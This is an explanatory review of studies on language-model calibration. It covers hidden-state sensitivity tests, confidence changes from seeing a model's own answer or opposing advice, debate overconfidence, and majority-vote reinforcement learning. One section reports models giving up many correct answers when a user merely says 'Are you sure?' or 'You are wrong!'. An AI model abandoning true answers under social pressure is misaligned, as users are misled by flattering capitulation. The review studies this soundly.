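Each question's result is an average over 40 trials. If confident errors were fragile, the hidden state should have moved further on the questions the model got confidently wrong. The table shows results at the final layer, and every column except the second comes from the standard prompt.

| Model | All questions | All questions, self-critical prompt | Confidently right | Confidently wrong | 95% interval for the difference |
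|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.97 | 10.15 | 16.82 | 17.11 | −0.65 to 1.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.12 | 9.42 | 14.98 | 15.26 | −0.70 to 1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.51 | 4.13 | 4.51 | 4.51 | −0.32 to 0.32 |

The preprint gives different averages from the other paper for the right and wrong groups: 16.45 and 16.55 for Llama, 13.06 and 13.37 for DeepSeek, and 4.74 and 4.73 for Qwen. These seem to cover only the domains Okutomi considers high-risk, because the preprint then extends the analysis to all domains. The averages over all 80 questions are the same in both papers. The gap between the right and wrong groups is small in both sets of results.

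The papers differ more in their conclusions. The preprint describes wrong answers as at least as stable as right ones, although in two of the three models the hidden states moved slightly further for the wrong answers. The workshop paper says only that there is no clear difference, which fits the results better.

Other disturbances gave similar results. On DeepSeek, with questions from four domains and eight levels of noise, the wrong group's sensitivity ranged from 0.185 below the right group's to 0.009 above it. Okutomi also reworded 12 questions from each group without changing their meaning. Under the standard prompt, the hidden states moved about 8% further for the wrong group on DeepSeek and 13% further on Qwen. These differences suggest that wrong answers are more fragile, but 24 questions are too few to establish that.

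### Why similar sensitivity doesn't show a stable error

Okutomi sorted the questions into right and wrong groups based on gpt-4.1-mini's confident answers, then measured hidden states in Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Those three models may have gotten different questions right and wrong, so the test doesn't isolate each model's own errors, as Okutomi acknowledges.

This mixing could hide a real difference. Suppose Llama was wrong on 60% of the questions where gpt-4.1-mini was confidently wrong and 30% of those where gpt-4.1-mini was confidently right. Suppose also that Llama's sensitivity was 1 higher on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right. The two groups would then differ by only 0.3, the difference Okutomi found.

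Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect. Okutomi compiled the questions, partly with the help of language models, and no independent annotators checked the labels. Any mistakes would put right answers in the group labelled wrong, and there is no reason for these to be less stable than other right answers.

The samples are also small, and with 40 questions in each group the test would reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The observed differences were at most 0.13 standard deviations, but for Llama the interval extends to 0.57. If sensitivity is normally distributed, that upper limit corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66, similar to that of some models' answer probabilities in the abstention experiments. Sensitivity is therefore unlikely to be an excellent detector of these errors, but it could still be a moderately useful one.

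Even a precise finding of no difference between the groups would not show that either is stable, since both could be equally unstable. The sensitivity measure has no threshold above which a state counts as unstable. A value of 17 means the final hidden state moved 17 times as far as the embeddings, but embeddings and hidden states have different scales, so this number alone does not show whether the state is stable.

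The measure also doesn't track whether the model's answer changes. A yes-or-no answer might stay the same after a large movement of the hidden state, or flip after a small one in the right direction. To find out whether an error persists, researchers have to check whether the model still gives the same answer with similar confidence.

Finally, stability in Okutomi's equations is a property of a loop that repeatedly updates the same state. The experiment measured a single pass through the network, in which each layer applies a different calculation. A language model loops when it generates text token by token, but the experiment did not follow a disturbance through any generated text. It therefore couldn't show an attractor, a state that a system returns to from a range of starting points.

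Repeated sampling provides better evidence that wrong answers can persist. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 gave everyone wrong answers to some hard science questions, despite random sampling and changes in wording. But the study did not examine the model's internal workings, so the errors could come from a false fact in its weights or a consistent mistake in its reasoning, without any feedback loop.

### Does a longer prompt explain the lower sensitivity?

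The self-critical prompt lowered sensitivity at every layer Okutomi measured, by an average of 39% for Llama and DeepSeek and 27% for Qwen. Okutomi interprets this as a stabilizing effect inside the model. Part of the drop could come from the prompt's length, because the sensitivity formula divides by the size of the noise.

If the noise covers every token, its total size grows with the square root of the number of tokens. For a standard prompt of 100 tokens, with 4,096 numbers in each embedding, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a total size of about 0.01 × √(100 × 4,096) = 6.4. For a self-critical prompt of 280 tokens, the size is 10.7. If the extra instructions have little influence on the last hidden state, that state moves about as far as before, but sensitivity falls by 40% because the noise is larger.

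A self-critical prompt about 2.8 times as long as the standard one could therefore produce the average reduction for Llama and DeepSeek without making anything more stable. This effect of length would be smaller if noise in the extra instructions also moved the hidden state.

Comparing layers helps to test this explanation. The noise is the same size in every layer, so if length were the only cause, all layers should show a similar reduction. Llama's reductions ranged from 35% to 44%, roughly as expected from length alone. Qwen's ranged from 46% in a middle layer to 8% in the last, so something else must also have changed. Adding neutral text to the standard prompt until both prompts were the same length would show how much of the effect comes from self-criticism. This problem affects the comparison between correctly and incorrectly answered questions less, because both groups used the same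 instructions.

Okutomi recommends self-criticism as a way to dislodge a model from a stable wrong answer. But if the stabilizing effect is real, a self-criticism prompt would make hidden states less responsive and so, by the same measure, harder to dislodge. The prompt could still help by leading the model to a different state in the first place, though the experiment did not test this.

### Proposed mechanisms

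Okutomi suggests two reasons why a wrong answer might resist disturbances. The first is large activations. Hidden states are much larger in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B. Both models normalize the hidden state before each main calculation, so a disturbance of fixed size changes the normalized state less when the original state is large.

This could explain why Qwen had the lowest sensitivity of the three models. But the evidence comes from comparing two models that differ in many other ways, and no experiment changed the size of the activations to test whether wrong answers became more persistent. The mechanism would also make right and wrong answers equally resistant to change, so it can't explain why a model settles on a wrong one. Large hidden states also don't always mean high confidence, since the entropy neurons described earlier enlarge the hidden state in a way that makes predictions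 less certain.

Okutomi adds that large activations could make a model resistant to small disturbances but liable to sudden changes. Attention, the part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to use, also relies on softmax. If one token scores much higher than the rest, small disturbances barely affect the selection. A disturbance just large enough to give another token the highest score could change the selection almost completely. Such an error would look stable in a test with weak noise but fragile in one with stronger noise.

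The second suggestion is that compressed representations could make errors stable. If a network turns different inputs into nearly the same hidden state, it may lose the detail that separates a right answer from a wrong one. Rewording the question would then have little effect, because the new wording would lead to nearly the same state. This explanation of confident errors is plausible but untested.

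### Testing related facts

Noise and rewording leave the subject of a question unchanged. Neighborhood consistency is a broader test of whether a model's answers to related questions agree with each other. If a model wrongly names Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan, a tester could also ask it which city the province's legislature meets in, or which province has Regina as its capital.

A model asked for the capital of Saskatchewan might answer "Saskatoon" in every sample but correctly place the legislature in Regina. Its related answer would not support the error, and a prompt that mentioned the legislature might correct it. If the model also placed the legislature in Saskatoon, its related answers would support the mistake, and the hint would be less likely to help. Agreement across samples would be the same in both cases. Neighborhood consistency measures how well the model's answers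 support each other, not whether they are true, since a consistent set of answers can still be entirely false.

### A more decisive experiment

A better test would use one model's own answers. Researchers would collect questions that the model answers with a confidence of about 0.9, check the answer key independently, and match right and wrong answers by subject, length and confidence. They would need about 400 right and 400 wrong answers to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations reliably.

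To test stability, researchers would have the model write out its reasoning, so that a disturbance could die away or grow. Partway through, they would change its hidden states for a few tokens. They could do this with activation steering, which Kumaran and colleagues used to change how often Gemma abstained, and vary the steering strength. They would then compare the answer, confidence and later hidden states with those from an undisturbed run. Other versions could reword the question, add evidence for the right answer or challenge the model over several turns.

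The possible explanations predict different results:

- If a confident error is fragile, even a weak push should change the answer, and it should stay changed.
- If the model is insensitive to the push, its hidden states should hardly move, so there would be no recovery to observe.
- If the error is an attractor, a weak push should visibly move the hidden states, but they should return, along with the same wrong answer and similar confidence. A push above some strength should move the model to a different answer, which should then persist in the same way.

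The researchers would then need a new set of questions, chosen without regard to whether the model's answers were right. They would select answers that the model gives with 0.9 confidence and that survive weak disturbances, and check how many are right. If 90% are right, the model has stable errors but is not overconfident in these answers. If only 60% are right, it has stable miscalibration.

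## What happens to confidence over repeated turns and training rounds?

A language model's output can return to it as input in two ways. In a conversation, each new answer depends on what the model has already written, but the weights stay fixed and the effect ends with the conversation. In training, developers can use a model's own answers to choose which answers to reinforce. That changes the weights, so an error can carry over into every later conversation. In both loops, confidence can change without any new evidence about the question.

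### Hiding and showing the first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested the first loop with two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered about 75% of them correctly.

After Gemma answered a question, a second prompt either showed its answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described another model, the adviser, which agreed with the first answer, opposed it or gave no visible answer. The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, in steps of ten points. The researchers invented the adviser so they could choose its answer and accuracy. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions. The researchers measured confidence by answer probability, corrected with temperature scaling.

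The design depends on hiding the first answer, which would not work with people because they remember what they said. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the prompt hid the first answer, but in only 13.1% when the prompt showed it. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were due to chance, because the researchers sampled answers at temperature 1. But showing Gemma its answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21, although this gave it no new information about the city. When the answer was visible and the adviser gave no opinion, Gemma never changed its answer.

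Simple copying doesn't explain this. In a very easy task, picking the even number from a pair, Gemma changed its answer 74.5% of the time when the prompt had replaced it with the wrong number, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real answer. Copying could still play a larger part on harder questions, where the error is less obvious.

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. In this condition, Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This fits the earlier finding that models are more confident in an answer that appears in their own turn. However, the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which could have reduced the answer's influence.

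### How a model can be both stubborn and oversensitive

Suppose Gemma has a confidence of 0.8 in answer B, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks A. The adviser had a 30% chance of picking A if B is right, and a 70% chance if A is right. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives

new confidence in B = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

An ideal observer would therefore keep B but lower its confidence by 0.17. When Gemma's answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule implies. In this example, its confidence would fall by 0.43, to 0.37, and Gemma would switch to A. Supporting advice moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as the rule implies.

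After the researchers removed the confidence boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice still counted double when the answer was visible. In the example, confidence would then fall by 0.34, but the boost of 0.21 would offset most of the fall and leave confidence at 0.67. Gemma would keep B and be slightly more confident than the ideal observer. The same model can therefore overreact to criticism and still look stubborn, because the two errors partly cancel.

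On average across all the trials with opposing advice, Gemma switched in 85.0% of cases when its answer was hidden, and its final confidence in that answer was 0.30 below the ideal. When its answer was visible, it switched in 39.2% of cases, and its final confidence was 0.09 above the ideal.

On a two-option question, advice from a 50% accurate adviser is no more informative than a coin toss, so an ideal observer would ignore it. With its initial answer hidden, Gemma usually switched in response to such advice if its initial confidence was below 0.77. The threshold was 0.92 for a 60% accurate adviser and 0.96 for a 70% accurate one, while an ideal observer would switch only below 0.60 and 0.70, respectively.

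The balance between the two errors depends on the model. When GPT-4o received opposing advice, its confidence moved 2.4 times as far as it should have. Even with its original answer visible, it switched in 84% of those cases, and its confidence ended 0.25 below the ideal. OpenAI's o1-preview also changed its answers less often when they were visible, but the researchers had no access to its answer probabilities. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice.

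The researchers fitted a statistical model based on these two effects to four-option factual questions, and it also predicted Gemma's behavior on school mathematics. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues later published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, where they describe the effects as competing mechanisms. A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), extends the argument to the confidence that models state.

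### Debates that both sides expect to win

Real disagreements usually come with arguments rather than a stated accuracy. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory.

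Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning average 50%, whoever judges it. This lets the researchers measure average overconfidence without an answer key. The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches, 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 after the closing speeches. If the bets are probabilities, overconfidence grew from 23 percentage points to 33.

In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with bets of at least 75. This can occasionally happen in a single debate even if both sides are calibrated, because neither could see the other's latest speech and so they had different information. Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible, which is slightly too strong. The mean bets are stronger evidence, because two calibrated sides can't both be optimistic on average.

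The researchers also had each model debate a copy of itself.

| Debate | Opening bet | Closing bet | Debates with both sides above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies, told that the opponent was equally capable | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies, told that the chance of winning was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |

Stating the right probability removed the initial overconfidence but not all of the increase. Bets in the last condition rose mainly between the opening and the rebuttal, and the later rise was not statistically significant.

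The prompts framed the bets as amounts of money, which makes the numbers harder to interpret. Someone with a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet might reasonably stake more than 60% of her budget. This could make the bets higher overall, but it doesn't explain why they rose from round to round.

Opposing speeches did not lower the debaters' confidence, although opposing advice sharply lowered Gemma's. One likely reason is that each debater had to keep writing arguments for its assigned side. In the experiments by Yoon and colleagues described earlier, reading one-sided reasoning also raised stated confidence. Researchers could test this explanation by asking a copy of the model that wrote none of the speeches to read the same debate and estimate each side's chances of winning.

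### Neutral questions and direct challenges

In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested whether confidence drifts when a user only asks for more detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each answered 15 questions, followed by four neutral prompts such as a request to explain the reasoning.

Confidence did not change on factual questions, where it was already close to 100%. On open-ended questions, it fell by 9.4 points for Claude, rose by 2.6 for GPT-5.2 and barely changed for Gemini. Each of these figures comes from only five questions. Across all 15 questions, only Claude's average change was statistically significant, a fall of 3.2 points, contrary to the study's prediction.

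The study also reports large changes in ECE, but these probably come from the grading. When Gemini answered the same questions again in fresh conversations, its ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005, although it had no memory of the earlier attempts and its confidence hardly changed. In the continuous conversation, its ECE over the five turns was 0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333. These values are almost exactly 5/15, 3/15, 5/15, 1/15 and 5/15, as one would expect if Gemini always stated nearly 100% confidence and only the number of answers marked wrong changed. A third of the questions had no single correct answer, so their marking could plausibly have varied.

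Challenges have much larger effects. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They then replied to every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run from the same point, with "You are wrong!" The table shows the number of right answers.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
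|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 gave up 72 right answers when asked whether it was sure and corrected only six wrong ones. Claude held steady when asked the same question, but when told it was wrong, it gave up 93 of its 131 right answers and corrected 11 of its 69 wrong ones. This challenge came after every answer, so it wasn't evidence of an error, as a firm challenge from an expert might be. The results don't show how many errors were stable, because replacing one wrong answer with another still counted as wrong.

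Saadat and Nemzer asked for confidence only after the first answer, so their test shows whether answers flipped but not how confidence changed. Their confidence score adds the stated percentage for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. Like the distance penalty described earlier, it rewards false certainty. Gemini scored highest, with 13,795 points, but would have got 13,800 by claiming 100% every time. GPT-5.2 scored 8,543, well above the 6,600 it would have got that way, so its average confidence in its wrong answers was at most 71%. Its answers were far less stable than Gemini's, but its confidence was clearly informative.

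In these studies, models became more confident when they saw their own answer or argued for their side, and less confident when an adviser disagreed. Neutral requests had small effects that differed between models. Whether a challenge makes a model change its answer seems to depend on both the model and the wording, so conversation doesn't consistently raise or lower a model's confidence.

### Repeated self-improvement

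A more deliberate version of the conversational loop has a model criticize its own answer and revise it several times. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with multiple-choice exam questions in Llama-2-7B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained for reasoning. They call the process self-improvement, but the rounds work by prompting and don't change the model's weights. In some versions, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of self-correction before the rounds began.

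They report that ECE rose over the rounds. Llama-2's accuracy also fell under the basic prompt, which would raise ECE even if confidence stayed the same. High-confidence answers were less accurate in the fifth round than in the first, which is better evidence of growing overconfidence. Step-by-step reasoning generally kept ECE lower, particularly for Llama-2.

Huang and colleagues also compared recalibrating before the first revision, after every revision and once at the end. They used a form of temperature scaling in which a small network sets the temperature. They report in the abstract that calibrating after every revision worked best, but in the results and conclusion they report that calibrating once at the end gave the lowest ECE.

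It is easy to explain why calibrating after the last revision worked better than calibrating at the start. Revisions change both the answers and the confidence, so a correction that suited the first answers no longer fits. It is harder to explain why calibrating every round also did worse, since that schedule ended with a correction too. For Llama-2, calibrating at the start and calibrating every round both gave a higher ECE than self-improvement without calibration. With only two small models, the results support checking calibration again after the last revision, but not a general rule about the best schedule.

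### Rewarding the majority answer

The second loop changes the model's weights. In test-time reinforcement learning, developers train a model on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question many times, and the training program rewards every response that gives the most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.55 and the right one with probability 0.45. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote and earns a reward of 1, while the right answer earns 0. With β at 1, the earlier formula for reward training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e, or about 2.7. If each round starts from the previous round's model, the probabilities change as follows.

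| Training round | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The model ends up giving a probability near 1 to an answer that was only slightly more probable than the alternatives at the start. If the penalty had always compared the model with its original version, that probability would have stopped at 0.77.

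The error in this simplified loop is stable in a way that Okutomi's experiments could not show. Whenever the wrong answer's probability is above 0.5, training moves it toward a fixed point at 1. If something lowered it from 0.96 to 0.80, further training would raise it again, but if it fell below 0.5, training would move it toward 0. This stability is a property of the training process, so it doesn't show that the finished model would return to the wrong answer after a disturbance during a conversation.

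*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports much the same process in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, when it was trained on difficult competition mathematics problems. The model's majority answers were nearly always wrong. As training continued, the share of samples giving the majority answer approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

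Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem. In the example above, a vote among 15 samples would pick the right answer by luck about 35% of the time in the first round, and a vote among more samples would pick it less often. The same paper found that training was steadier with 64 samples per question than with 16, but steadier votes help only when the majority is right.

Giving smaller rewards for weaker majorities slows the loop. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) sets the reward for the chosen answer to its share of the samples. In the example, the first reward would be 0.55 instead of 1, and the wrong answer's probability would rise to 0.68, 0.81 and 0.90 over three rounds. The method also withholds this reward when agreement is too weak, which could stop the loop before it starts. But another part of its reward favors low-entropy responses, which directly rewards confidence whether or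 not the answer is right.

### Why this training can still improve accuracy

Majority rewards often work well, and they don't require an answer key. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) tested them with seven models and five benchmarks and found an average gain of 20.4 points over the untrained models. Their own method, which also uses how similar the reasoning is and how confident the model was in generating it, gained 21.7 points, also without an answer key.

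Such gains are possible because a model's most common answer is often more accurate than a single sample. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on 70% of the questions. On the other 30%, it gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.7. A single sample is right 51% of the time, but the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions. If training continues until the model always gives what was originally its most common answer, the accuracy of a single sample rises by 19 percentage points.

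Calibration gets much worse in the same example. Before training, the majority answer makes up 63% of the samples on average, slightly below its accuracy of 70%. After training, it makes up all of the samples, but its accuracy is still 70%. Individual attempts have become more accurate, but agreement now exceeds accuracy by 30 points. So a gain in accuracy from majority rewards isn't evidence that the model's confidence has become more reliable.

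*TRUER* (2026) describes another reason why wrong majorities can do less harm than expected, which it calls the "lucky hit" effect. Suppose ten samples contain four copies of one wrong answer, five other wrong answers and one right answer. The program takes the repeated wrong answer as the label, but it correctly gives no reward to the five other errors. Half the rewards are therefore correct, although training still reinforces the most common error and gives the right answer nothing.

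### Evidence from outside the loop

A check that doesn't depend on the model's own vote can reverse the loop. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool and gives verified ones more weight. Suppose 11 of 20 samples give a wrong answer and nine give the right one. The tool approves one of the wrong samples and six of the right ones, and each approved sample counts as five votes. The right answer then wins by 33 votes to 15. With β at 1 again, its probability would rise from 0.45 to 0.69 in one round. Ordinary voting would then reinforce it as the majority answer.

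Such checks are most useful on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that the share of questions whose majority answer was wrong rose sharply with difficulty. A tool can help most when a program can test the answer, as with a calculation, but many factual questions need a reliable document or a person who knows the answer.

A second model used as a checker doesn't necessarily provide outside evidence. *TRUER* points out that some methods train the checker on majority answers, so the checker can learn the majority's mistakes. Its approval would then make an error look better supported without adding independent information.

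A perfect answer key only partly prevents overconfidence, because rewarding correctness alone can still produce it. Damani and colleagues add a calibration reward, but this also needs the answer key, because a model's agreement with itself can't show how often it is right.
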